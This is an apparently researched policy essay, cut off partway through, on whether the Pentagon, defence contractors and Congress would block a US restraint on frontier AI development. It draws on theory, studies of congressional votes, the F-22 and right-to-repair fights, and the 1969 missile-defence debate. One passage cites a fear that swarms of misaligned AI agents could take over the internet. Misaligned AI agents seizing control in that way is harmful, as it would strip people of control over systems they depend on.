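# Would the military-industrial complex block a domestic restraint on AI development?

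## What the claim says and who the actors are

The military-industrial complex is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), the firms that sell to it and the members of Congress who fund and oversee both, considered as a single group with shared interests. A pessimistic view of American AI policy holds that this group would block any coordinated domestic limit on AI development, whoever else supported the limit. If that view is right, campaigners for a limit could win over the public and the AI companies and still fail to get one.

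The question became practical in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argued for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models, the most capable of their time, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, agreed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). President Donald Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins with AI wins". A day later, he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong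 answer to calls for a slowdown. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink described AI as a race the United States cannot lose, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), a Hungarian account of a Politico story.

The developers asked, and the president and the military refused. Their refusal fits both the pessimistic view and the possibility that Trump made up his own mind without any influence from the Pentagon. Telling these explanations apart requires some definitions.

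### Three accounts of the complex

President Dwight Eisenhower made the term "military-industrial complex" famous in his televised farewell of 17 January 1961 (full text in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*). He said the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War. By 1961 it had a permanent one, three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and yearly military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations. He warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", by the military and the arms industry together, so the danger he described does not require a plot. He also called the need for the industry imperative. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Ike Really Said* complains that people who dislike the military or industry use his phrase as an insult he never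 intended. The complaint is partly fair, though he did say that the potential for a "disastrous rise of misplaced power" would persist.

Five years before the speech, the sociologist C. Wright Mills gave a much broader account in *The Power Elite* (1956). He argued that the heads of the largest corporations, senior military officers and the top of the executive branch formed a single national elite, whose members came from similar backgrounds, moved between one another's institutions, and made the most important decisions, including those on war and peace. He placed Congress at a middle level of power, where politicians bargain over less important matters.

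In *The Iron Triangle* (1981), a study of eight large contractors, the defence analyst Gordon Adams described a smaller group made up of the Pentagon, the contractors and the congressional committees that handle military policy and money. Each supplies what another needs, and outsiders find it hard to break into the group.

The three accounts differ over Congress. Eisenhower named only the military and the arms industry, Mills gave Congress a lesser role, and Adams made its committees a full partner. They also differ over how far the power extends, which matters more for AI. Eisenhower left this open. In Mills's account, the elite could stop a limit on a civilian technology as easily as it could start a war. Adams's triangle governs weapons and military budgets. A law on how companies train AI models would normally go through other committees, such as those for commerce and the judiciary,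 where contractors have fewer allies, unless somebody attached it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

Eisenhower's speech also contained two warnings that people quote less often. He warned that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars, and that public policy might become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite", which he called an "equal and opposite danger". In AI, the government depends on the researchers more than they depend on it, because the Pentagon is buying a technology that it did not build and could not easily replace. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece from before Trump's second term, points out that the great majority of AI breakthroughs come from industry rather than government.

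### The members in 2026

The Pentagon is at the centre of the group. Its budget for fiscal 2026 reached $1 trillion, up more than 13 percent from the year before, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum directing the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to The Nation (2026). The memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, in a sentence about system architecture. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026), the blogger Jackie Singh objects that it takes the race for granted. In November the department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to a release carried by Soldier Systems (2026).

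The large weapons makers around it include Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing. They are defence contractors in the strict sense, firms that earn a substantial part of their revenue from military contracts. Several newer companies that sell software and autonomous machines also fit this definition. Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to handle battlefield data, and Anduril and Shield AI build autonomous aircraft and the software that flies them. Investors put a record $37.9 billion into defence technology in the third quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook data reported in *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

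AI developers are at the edge of the military-industrial complex because they sell to the Pentagon but get most of their money elsewhere. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform, according to a release from the War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The meaning of the claim depends on whether AI developers count as members of the complex, since the heads of several of these firms asked for the slowdown.

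The last members are the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which write the defence bill, and the appropriations subcommittees, which provide the money. The Pentagon's AI chief reports to them in public. In May, for instance, Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) described his office's work to a House Armed Services subcommittee.

### What would count as a restraint, and as blocking it

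A coordinated domestic restraint is a limit on AI development that binds all leading developers in one country, by law or by an agreement the government permits. People use words like "pause" and "guardrails" for different measures, and the military has more at stake in some than in others.

- **A cap on training** forbids developers to build models above some level, usually of computing power, or to do so for some period. The open letter of 2023 that asked for a six-month pause belongs here.
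- **A licence before release** lets developers train what they like but obliges them to pass tests before anyone can use it. Amodei leaned this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he counted, among the things that keep a model under control, its developers' readiness or obligation to withhold it if they see signs of trouble.
- **An agreed slowdown among firms** needs no new regulator. It does need the government's consent, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law.
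- **Limits on military use** leave development alone and restrict what the armed forces may do with a finished model, for example in choosing targets.

A cap on training would affect the Pentagon even if the law never mentioned the military, because AI is a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses, and the armed forces use the same models as everyone else. Congress could spare the military from a licensing requirement altogether by adding a national-security exemption, a clause that frees military or intelligence work from a rule that binds everyone else. Limits on military use affect the Pentagon most but barely slow AI development. They are not strictly restraints on development, so a fight over them is only indirect evidence of how the Pentagon would treat a cap.

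Opponents can block a limit in four ways. They can defeat it outright, weaken it with amendments or exemptions until it binds nobody important, delay it until it no longer matters, or let it pass and reverse it later. In AI, the delay may not need to be long. Amodei feared in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. On that estimate, a Congress that spent a year on hearings would have blocked a limit without voting on it. As an example of reversal, soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to terminate his predecessor's measures on advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Objection alone does not count as blocking, so a general who testifies against a bill has not blocked it if it passes intact and stays in force.

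### The claim as an argument

Stated with its assumptions in view, the claim has four premises:

1. The military-industrial complex exists as a group with a common interest.
2. A coordinated domestic restraint on AI would harm that interest.
3. The group has the power to stop the restraint.
4. Nothing offered in exchange would change its mind.

If all four hold, a restraint fails. If any is false, a restraint may still fail, but for another reason or only some of the time.

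The evidence that members of the complex share a common interest is mixed. The Pentagon barred Anthropic from military contracts in 2026 after the company insisted on safeguards, yet the National Security Agency, itself part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model. A recently departed senior official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that shutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament", the same phrase the Pentagon's AI chief used to argue against a slowdown. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) found doubters among uniformed military leaders, and in Osmonbekov's article the head of Second Front Systems, a defence software firm, calls the Pentagon an "Industrial Age organization". But most of these people disagree about suppliers, safeguards and the speed of purchasing, and almost none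 of them wants American AI to improve more slowly. The members of the complex plainly do not act as one, but they could still share an interest in defeating a cap on training.

It is not obvious how much a restraint would harm them. The Pentagon clearly has a stake, since GenAI.mil had more than two million users in a single week. Amodei has written that models like Mythos are now tools of "national strategic consequence", which is a reason for caution but equally a reason for a military to want the next one. Lockheed Martin would not clearly lose if frontier models arrived two years late, because its F-35 fighter took 23 years to go from contract to clearance for full-rate production. It might even gain, since a slower pace would give it more time to respond to newer rivals that boast of flying an autonomous jet within two years of conceiving it.

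The events of 2026 show the Pentagon's power as a customer. A federal appeals court upheld its ban on Anthropic in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). But the Pentagon's ability to drop one supplier is poor evidence that it could defeat a law that binds every supplier.

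The last premise is that compensation, meaning money, programmes or promises given to a group so that it accepts a limit, would not end the opposition of the military and its contractors. If the premise means that compensation never works, a single case in which either group dropped its opposition in return for something would refute it. They might still demand more for accepting a limit on AI than anyone would offer.

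### Other reasons a restraint might fail

A domestic restraint on AI could fail for four reasons that do not involve the military-industrial complex. The first is the AI industry's commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for market share and investors' cash. He adds that Anthropic is currently winning that race, which gives its rivals a reason to suspect a slowdown that would preserve its lead. The second is fear of China, since legislators may sincerely believe that a domestic limit would give China the lead. The third is the president's own preference, though it is less fixed than his September remarks suggest, since Klare describes two directives from June 2026 as a turn towards a more cautious stance. The fourth is ordinary inaction, since Congress fails to pass most bills, and Garekar (2026), in *Why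 Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes it as divided and inactive on AI.

These explanations overlap. Responsible Statecraft reports that Meta put more than $85 million into a campaign whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". A legislator who then votes against regulation out of fear of China also unknowingly serves a commercial interest. Still, each explanation leaves different evidence.

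| Main cause of the failure | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The military-industrial complex | Pentagon officials or contractors working against the limit; legislators with military contracts in their districts voting differently from otherwise similar colleagues |
| Commercial AI interests | AI developers and investors leading the opposition, and keeping it up after the military has won an exemption |
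| Fear of China | Objections from people with no contracts at stake, which fade if China accepts a limit that others can verify |
| The president's preference | Government policy changing with the president while the Pentagon's view stays the same |
| Inaction in Congress | A bill that dies without a hearing or an organised opponent, alongside similar bills with no military bearing |

A national-security exemption is an especially useful test. If opposition collapses once Congress adds one, the military was probably the obstacle, but a concession could end its opposition, so the fourth premise is false.

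The record of 2026 alone cannot settle much, because nearly all the suspected causes pushed in the same direction at the same time. The order of events doesn't help either. Michael dismissed the "doom loop" of AI fears on 10 September, before Amodei's essay appeared, and Trump dismissed talk of extinction the same day. Evidence from 2023, under President Joe Biden, helps a little more. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, flatly rejected the proposal of "taking a knee for six months". The Pentagon therefore held this view before Trump returned to office. Yet Biden's administration still adopted rules for advanced models, though milder than a pause, and the next president removed them.

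In 1958 the political scientist Robert Dahl argued to Mills's readers that to show an elite rules, one must find decisions on which the elite wanted one thing, others wanted another, and the elite regularly got its way. Applying this test to the military-industrial complex means looking at limits that a president or a majority in Congress actually wanted and the Pentagon or its contractors did not.

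## How defence contractors influence Congress

The third premise of the pessimistic claim requires that the military-industrial complex can stop a limit on AI. To do that, contractors must be able to get legislators to act for them. Scholars and campaigners point to local jobs, campaign money, the hiring of former officials and friendly committee members as sources of this influence. Some of these would work much better against a limit on AI weapons than against a cap on AI training.

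### From a contract to a vote

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. When a large group lobbies, every member benefits whether or not they helped, so most leave the work to others and little gets done. In a small group, one firm's share of the benefit may exceed the whole cost of lobbying, in which case the firm will lobby even if nobody joins it. In 2009 Congress argued over seven more F-22 fighters, which would have cost $1.75 billion, or less than $6 per American. Hardly anyone writes to a senator over $6, but Lockheed Martin, which built the plane, bought national advertisements. Olson's argument applies to dairy farmers as much as to arms makers, and would apply to AI developers too.

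Contractors can spread a programme's work across many states so that more people would lose out if it were cancelled. The firm that wins the contract buys parts and services from suppliers in those states, and the suppliers hire people while the programme is young and few outsiders are paying attention. If somebody later proposes to cancel it, legislators hear from employers in their own districts, and they can defend the weapon as a source of jobs without arguing that the country needs it. Engineering explains some of the spread, since a fighter has thousands of specialised parts. But the number of states involved has no bearing on how well a plane flies, and a firm that advertises that number is addressing legislators.

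Local jobs also give the government leverage. During the fight over missile defence in the late 1960s, Time reported speculation in the Capitol about which opponents would waver if the administration pressured them. Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire would suffer badly if the Pentagon closed the Portsmouth naval base, an important local employer. The magazine considered George Aiken of Vermont almost immune to pressure, and noted that his 1968 primary campaign had cost about $17.

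Most legislators now need a lot of money to campaign, and defence contractors supply some of it. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, so a contractor sets up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from employees and passes them on. Tripathi (2000), in *PAC Contributions and Defense Contracting*, studied these donations to House members from 1980 to 1994 and found that the size of the defence budget was a primary factor in how much contractors gave, as one would expect if firms give more when there is more to win. However, all corporate PAC money makes up only about 10 percent of spending on congressional campaigns, and major companies spend far more on lobbying, according to *Corporate PAC Campaign Contributions in Perspective*.

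Contractors hire from the Pentagon partly because lobbyists are more effective when they know a programme, the people who run it and how the department makes decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the 14 largest contractors employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon in 2019. The prospect of such a job may also make serving officials more lenient towards a future employer. People also move from contractors to the Pentagon. Mark Esper was a senior lobbyist for the missile maker Raytheon before he became secretary of the Army and then of defence. These moves affect the Pentagon first, and influence Congress mainly because legislators rely on the Pentagon for technical advice. Hiring for influence is also hard to distinguish from ordinary hiring, since a firm that builds submarines will want people who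 understand them.

Members of Congress whose districts contain bases or weapons plants have good reason to seek seats on the armed services committees, which shape the defence bill at both the start and the end of the process. After the House and Senate pass different versions of the bill, the committees' leaders play the main role in negotiating the final one, a stage called conference. A clause can therefore win majorities in both chambers and still be removed, and a contractor that wants it removed needs to persuade only the negotiators.

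### What studies of votes have found

Since the Vietnam War, political scientists have studied how much contracts and donations affect the votes of otherwise similar legislators, and most have found that the effect is small.

Bernstein and Anthony (1974), in *The ABM Issue in the Senate, 1968–1970*, analysed 14 Senate votes about an anti-ballistic missile system, a defence against incoming nuclear missiles. For each year, they placed senators on a scale from support to opposition that reproduced at least 98 percent of the individual votes. Ideology explained senators' positions on the scale better than party or the likely economic benefit to their states, and did so more clearly each year. Nearly all the senators who switched sides moved from a position at odds with their ideology to one in line with it. The votes concerned a single weapon at the height of an unpopular war, so they may have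 divided senators along ideological lines more than usual. Bernstein and Anthony also expected economic incentives to count for more in the House, where one plant can dominate a district in a way it rarely dominates a state.

The political scientist James Lindsay wrote two articles on whether local contracts sway members of Congress, one in 1990 on votes about strategic weapons and one in 1991 on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Both found that members' general views on policy explained far more about their positions than the value of local contracts did. *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives* describes earlier studies of both chambers that also found weak links, or none, between local military spending and hawkish votes. *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 1991) combines an analysis of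 committee and floor behaviour with case studies of the Trident submarine and three missile programmes, and concludes that Congress's influence over nuclear weapons policy had grown dramatically since the 1960s.

Donations are harder to study than contracts because firms choose whom to support. Suppose 200 House members would vote for any bomber and 235 would vote against it. A bomber maker gives $5,000 to each of the 200 supporters, perhaps to help them win their next elections, and nothing to the others. Donations would then match votes perfectly, even though the money had not changed any votes.

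Fleisher (1993), in *PAC Contributions and Congressional Voting on National Defense*, tried to separate the effect of donations on House votes from the effect of votes on donations. He used two-stage least squares, which first predicts each member's donations from other information and then tests whether the predicted donations help to explain the votes. The votes should not have affected these predicted donations. Ideology had a powerful effect. Contractors' money had an effect that was statistically significant but, in Fleisher's word, marginal. It was larger for moderates, whose ideology gave them less guidance, and he concluded that it could change the result of a close vote. If the factors used to predict donations also affect votes in other ways, some of the apparent effect of money is spurious.

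Another approach is to study legislators who no longer need donations. Bronars and Lott (1997) compared the votes of retiring members in their last term with their earlier votes. If donations had led members to vote against their own preferences, their voting should have changed once they stopped running for office. It barely did, which suggests that donors had mostly backed people who already agreed with them. The test is weaker for defence, because a retiring member of an armed services committee may hope for a job with a contractor and so still have a reason to please it.

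Donations are also small relative to the value of the policies at stake, which casts doubt on the idea that firms simply buy votes. Ansolabehere (2002) discusses an estimate that, without donations from the sugar industry, the House in 1985 would have voted 210 to 203 to end the sugar subsidy, instead of keeping it by 267 to 146. If so, $192,000 bought a policy worth more than $5 billion over five years, and it is hard to see why the industry, or anyone else with a similar interest, gave so little. However, expert testimony published by the Campaign Legal Center reports that money from farm groups did raise the chance of a vote in their favour, and that dairy donations from the 1983–84 election cycle and early 1985 affected a vote late in 1985. The donations came before the vote, but this does not prove that they influenced it, since a donor can often predict how a long-standing ally will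 vote.

Donations may help contractors get meetings more reliably than they change votes. In a field experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters, and tell a random selection of those offices that the supporters were campaign donors. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when told this. The donors were individuals and the subject was unrelated to weapons, but random assignment rules out the possibility that donors got more meetings because they gave to politicians who were already friendly to them. Contractors with large lobbying staffs can presumably get meetings without donating, so the result probably understates their access.

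The main challenge to the older findings comes from *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues*, a peer-reviewed article which argues that most researchers have defined economic interest too narrowly. They count the contracts and bases in a constituency but ignore its stake in the wider goals of security policy, such as open markets abroad. Ideology may also reflect economic interests, because voters who depend on military spending tend to elect people who already favour it. Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014) found support for military spending strongest among members whose districts depended most on it, often rural places with few other large employers. In her account, a district's dependence mattered more than how much money it received. If so, a contractor should gain less influence from a small supplier in each of 44 states than from one plant that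 a town cannot do without.

The studies of votes can detect influence only where legislators vote on the record, and much of the defence bill never comes to a separate vote.

### The end of the F-22

The F-22 is a stealth fighter that the Air Force designed during the Cold War to defeat Soviet aircraft. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that production would stop at 187 planes. The F-22 had flown no missions in Iraq or Afghanistan, and he wanted the money for those wars. Lockheed Martin said that the programme supported 95,000 jobs at about a thousand suppliers in 44 states, and one of its advertisements read "300 million protected, 95,000 employed".

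Nearly every senator's state had some of those suppliers. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 13 to 11 to add the seven extra planes to the defence bill. President Barack Obama promised to veto any bill that contained them. The committee's Democratic chairman, Carl Levin, then proposed removing them, together with its senior Republican, John McCain, who had run against Obama the year before. The Senate agreed on 21 July by 58 votes to 40.

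The vote reflected local interests. Both senators from Georgia, where Lockheed Martin assembled the plane, voted to keep it, as did both from Connecticut, where Pratt & Whitney made its engines, even though the Georgians were conservative Republicans and the Connecticut senators usually voted with the Democrats. But there were too few such states to save the plane. Most senators represented states where the F-22 supported a modest number of jobs, and the president, the defence secretary and McCain had all given them reasons to vote against the plane.

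The military was divided. The Air Force had long wanted 381 of the planes, and in June the general in charge of its combat aircraft wrote that a fleet of 187 would put the national military strategy at high risk. By then, the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff had publicly accepted that limit. Both had held their posts for less than a year. Gates had dismissed their predecessors in 2008, officially over lapses in handling nuclear weapons.

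Lockheed Martin had a reason not to fight to the end for the plane, because it stood to gain from a larger programme. In the same speech, Gates announced that the Pentagon would buy more of the company's newer F-35s and said that jobs on the F-35 would more than double within two years. Later that month, Lockheed Martin's finance chief said the company was disappointed but would accept the decision. This comes close to refuting the premise that compensation never works, but nobody has shown that the company gave up the plane in exchange for the F-35 orders.

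The limit on F-22 production lasted. The final bill left out the money the House had approved for parts for 12 more planes, and the last F-22 left the factory in 2011. When Congress later asked what restarting production would cost, the Air Force estimated about $50 billion for 194 aircraft and did not pursue the idea.

### The repair clause

The 2025 fight over the military's "right to repair" was about access to manuals, drawings and diagnostic software. A contractor that controls the technical data for a weapon can require the military to hire it for repairs. In one case described in The Intercept's *Congress Quietly Kills Military "Right to Repair"* (2025), service members had to wait for a contractor to fly in from Norway to fix a simple part. In another, a manufacturer told the military to buy a new CT scanner to replace one that had broken down in a combat zone. Operations and maintenance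 take about 40 percent of the Pentagon's budget, so contractors had a lot of income at stake.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, wrote a clause that would have barred the Pentagon, with certain exceptions, from signing a contract unless the company agreed to hand over the data needed to operate and maintain the equipment. The Senate passed it as part of the defence bill. The House passed its own repair provisions, including one that would have given the military access to data "as a service". Critics compared that to a music subscription, in which the company keeps the songs and can change the price.

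According to Roll Call's *Defense contractors fight back against NDAA repair language*, the industry answered the Senate clause with a lobbying and publicity blitz. The head of the Aerospace Industries Association argued in a newspaper article that the clause would "cripple innovation". The Professional Services Council, which represents hundreds of contractors, told the leaders of the armed services committees in a letter that commercial firms could not give up control of their "crown jewels". *Defense Right to Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, called the clause "a solution in search of a problem" and warned that it would weaken the incentive to invest in new weapons. The contractors had a point, since they pay for some of the underlying research themselves, but their argument was weakest for equipment developed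 at public expense.

The executive branch nominally supported repair rights. In April 2025 Hegseth had ordered the Army to put them into new contracts, and the secretaries of all three military departments had expressed some support for the idea. But nobody threatened a veto, and the White House's formal statement on the Senate bill backed only the "intent" of the clause and asked to keep working on its wording so that it would also protect companies' intellectual property. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had told a House hearing in July that the data-as-a-service approach was "innovative" and that his department was still looking for the right balance.

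The negotiators removed the clause behind closed doors and published the result on 7 December. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Defense Funding and Policies Set for Next Year* (2025) explains that the clause was replaced by Section 805, which requires the Pentagon to build a digital system to track and manage its technical data. Morrison Foerster's *FY26 NDAA Taking Stock of Repair Data* (2025) adds that the department had 90 days to set up the inventory, which would show where the data are, what the government may do with them, and whether contractors comply with the rules on marking data as their own. The Pentagon must work with industry to fill any gaps the inventory reveals. The section therefore gives the Pentagon a better list of the data it lacks, but places no general duty on contractors to supply them. Trump signed the law on 18 December, and Wilson's *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization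 Act* (2025) notes that both chambers had passed it by wide margins. The contractors' success would not show up in a study of recorded votes.

Contractors were probably responsible for the removal of the right-to-repair clause from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), but this has not been proven. A campaigner told The Intercept that it was "pretty clear" contractors had pressed hard to remove the clause, but the meetings were secret. Senators Warren and Sheehy blamed "career bureaucrats and corporate interests" for defending the existing system, which suggests that resistance also came from inside the government (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Sheehy Blast Removal of Right to Repair from NDAA*, 2025).

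Some of the companies that lobbied hardly count as defence contractors. *John Deere, Garmin, and Philips may have undermined military right to repair* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) describes disclosures showing that these makers of tractors, navigation devices and medical scanners were among the firms that spent millions of dollars on lobbying related to the defence bill, in some cases specifically on repair. In AsphaltPro's *NDAA Excludes Right to Repair Language* (2025), an equipment dealers' association writes that it "actively lobbied against" the repair clause. Civilian companies face their own right-to-repair campaigns, and a military rule would have set a precedent.

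### Why one limit passed and the other failed

Contractors had local jobs, money and friendly legislators in both fights. The F-22 dispute ended in a public vote on a single question, after a veto threat had made the president's position clear, and senators who wanted the plane had to say so on the record. The repair clause disappeared from a bill of thousands of pages without anyone having to vote against it, and legislators could then only accept or reject the whole bill. The administration supported the idea in principle but did nothing decisive to save it.

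The contractors' alternatives also differed. Lockheed Martin had the F-35 to fall back on, whereas nobody offered the industry anything to replace its repair income. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that contractors are strongest when they want to remove a technical clause late and in private, and that a president who actively opposes them can beat them even when they have suppliers in 44 states.

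The 2026 defence bills will test this further. Repair provisions returned in both chambers' bills, Robertson reported in July in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (2026). The same month, the Marine Corps' second-in-command described in a letter the problems that contractors' restrictions were causing, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026). The new provisions are tougher in one respect. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), they would presume that the government has broad rights in everything a contractor delivers, unless the contractor shows otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence". The business lobby wants Congress to change them, and to keep Section 805.

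Business groups have also opposed limits on contractors' payouts to shareholders, even though the idea is close to the president's own policy. In January 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to restrict share buybacks, dividends and executive bonuses at contractors that underperform. A Senate committee then approved a clause that would forbid contracts with companies that pay out money to shareholders, unless they obtain a waiver tied to a plan for investing in defence. NOTUS's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Lobbies Against Defense Stock Buyback Proposal* reports that 20 business groups fought a narrower House version.

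Circumstances again make it easier to remove a provision quietly. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2026), a watchdog group, reported in September that the House had passed its defence bill by only 216 votes to 212. The Senate had failed to bring its own bill to the floor, so the negotiators might have to work from the committee's draft. An AI limit attached to the defence bill would go through the same negotiations.

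### What a limit on AI would cost each industry

By Olson's reasoning, firms will fight a limit roughly in proportion to what it would cost them. A cap on training and a limit on military use would affect different companies.

A cap on training would barely affect the large weapons makers. Lockheed Martin had sales of about $75 billion in 2025, nearly all from aircraft, missiles, ships' systems and spacecraft that sell whether or not frontier models improve. Palantir is more exposed, because its software runs on other companies' models and its customers expect the software to get better. It had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025, including about $1.9 billion from the US government. But a cap would leave existing models in place, so Palantir could keep selling its current products. If slower progress cost it a tenth of its US government revenue, a guess for illustration, it would lose about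 $190 million a year.

The large AI and cloud companies have invested far more than the defence contractors. At the start of 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, and Amazon planned about $200 billion. Much of each sum was for AI. The five largest defence contractors have paid shareholders more than $100 billion since 2020, more than twice their capital spending, according to the senators behind the buyback clause. That implies the contractors' combined capital spending over that period was roughly $50 billion, less than a third of what Alphabet alone planned for one year. Data centres also run finished models, so a cap would not make all the AI companies' investment worthless. If we again assume that a tenth of it depended on training larger models, Alphabet would have at least $17.5 billion at risk, about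 90 times Palantir's hypothetical loss.

A limit on military use would instead hurt defence contractors more than AI developers. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, and a strict rule against letting machines choose targets would threaten some of that work. Anduril's and Shield AI's main products could lose their purpose. Military sales are small for the AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Google's equalled about 0.1% of Alphabet's planned investment for 2026.

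| Companies | Cap on frontier training | Limit on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Large weapons makers, such as Lockheed Martin | Little direct loss | Some work on autonomous aircraft and weapons |
| Newer contractors, such as Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI | Slower improvement in products that use frontier models; existing sales continue | Potentially their main products |
| Cloud companies, such as Alphabet and Amazon | Part of an investment of well over $100 billion a year each | A small share of revenue |
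| AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | The next generation of their main product | Contracts of up to $200 million each |

These figures leave out the Pentagon, which would lose capability rather than revenue in a slowdown. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the department for the year. The four developers' contracts together, even at their full value, are less than 0.1 percent of that, so the department's objection to a slowdown cannot be about protecting them.

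The companies that build frontier models and the data centres behind them therefore have the most money to lose from a cap. Weapons makers might still oppose a cap for fear of the precedent, as the tractor and scanner companies opposed a rule written for the military. But Lockheed Martin would have little reason to lobby for AI training as hard as it once lobbied for the F-22.

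## The missile-defence fight of 1969 to 1976

In the fight over missile defence, the president wanted to build the weapon, not stop it as in the F-22 dispute. Senators, scientists and people who lived near the planned sites opposed the plan. They lost the main votes of 1969 and 1970, but by 1976 the United States had shut the only site it finished, after spending nearly $6 billion on a system meant to have up to twelve.

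### What the systems were meant to do

The American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) design used two interceptors, both armed with nuclear warheads. The long-range Spartan would meet incoming warheads at altitudes of up to 100 miles. The much faster Sprint would intercept any that got through inside the atmosphere, where air resistance strips away light decoys. AT&T's Bell Laboratories and Western Electric led the work, McDonnell Douglas made the Spartan, Martin Marietta made the Sprint, and Raytheon and General Electric built the main radars.

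The Army had pressed for an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system since 1960, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara kept refusing. One reason was a Pentagon study of 1963–64, which found that to keep 70 percent of Americans alive in a nuclear war, the United States would have to spend at least two dollars for every dollar the Soviet Union added to its attacking forces. Saving 90 percent would take six dollars. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi 2010), a history based on the Nixon archives, describes how President Lyndon Johnson overruled McNamara in 1967, partly for fear that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap". The result was Sentinel, a thin defence against the few simple missiles that China might soon have.

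Ten of Sentinel's fifteen planned locations were major cities. Residents feared that a warhead might explode by accident, and critics warned that the bases would be "megaton magnets" that drew Soviet fire onto the people nearby. Protesters marched under the slogan "No bombs in the backyard!", according to Time.

Many scientists thought that the system would fail even if every part worked. A light decoy travels just as a warhead does above the atmosphere, so an attacker could use decoys to make the defence waste its Spartan interceptors. Each site also relied on one large radar to guide its interceptors, so an enemy could disable the whole site by destroying that radar. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that opponents also worried that the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles.

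### From Sentinel to the tied vote

For years Congress had voted money for missile defence that the administration did not spend, but the protests helped turn many members against it. In February 1969 the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, later said the halt was meant "to pull the teeth of public criticism". On 14 March Nixon announced a replacement, Safeguard, which used almost the same equipment. Its first two sites would protect Minuteman nuclear missiles in Montana and North Dakota, far from big cities. *Missile Defense* (Schwartz, 1997) puts the expected cost of the whole system at $10.3 billion.

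The plan still faced strong opposition in the Senate despite the new locations. Four days before the announcement, a Nixon adviser had estimated that a modified plan would lose there 58 to 42. Congress had traditionally relied on the government's own experts for advice on weapons, but that March its committees also began to hear outside scientists. Every former presidential science adviser opposed Safeguard. Kissinger sent a colleague the names of some scientists who "probably" favoured the system, under the title "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM". The Senate Armed Services Committee approved deployment by only 10 votes to 7. University of Toronto Libraries' *30 June 1969* describes a Canadian diplomatic cable which reported that the losing side would file a minority report against a major defence system, something most observers could not remember happening before.

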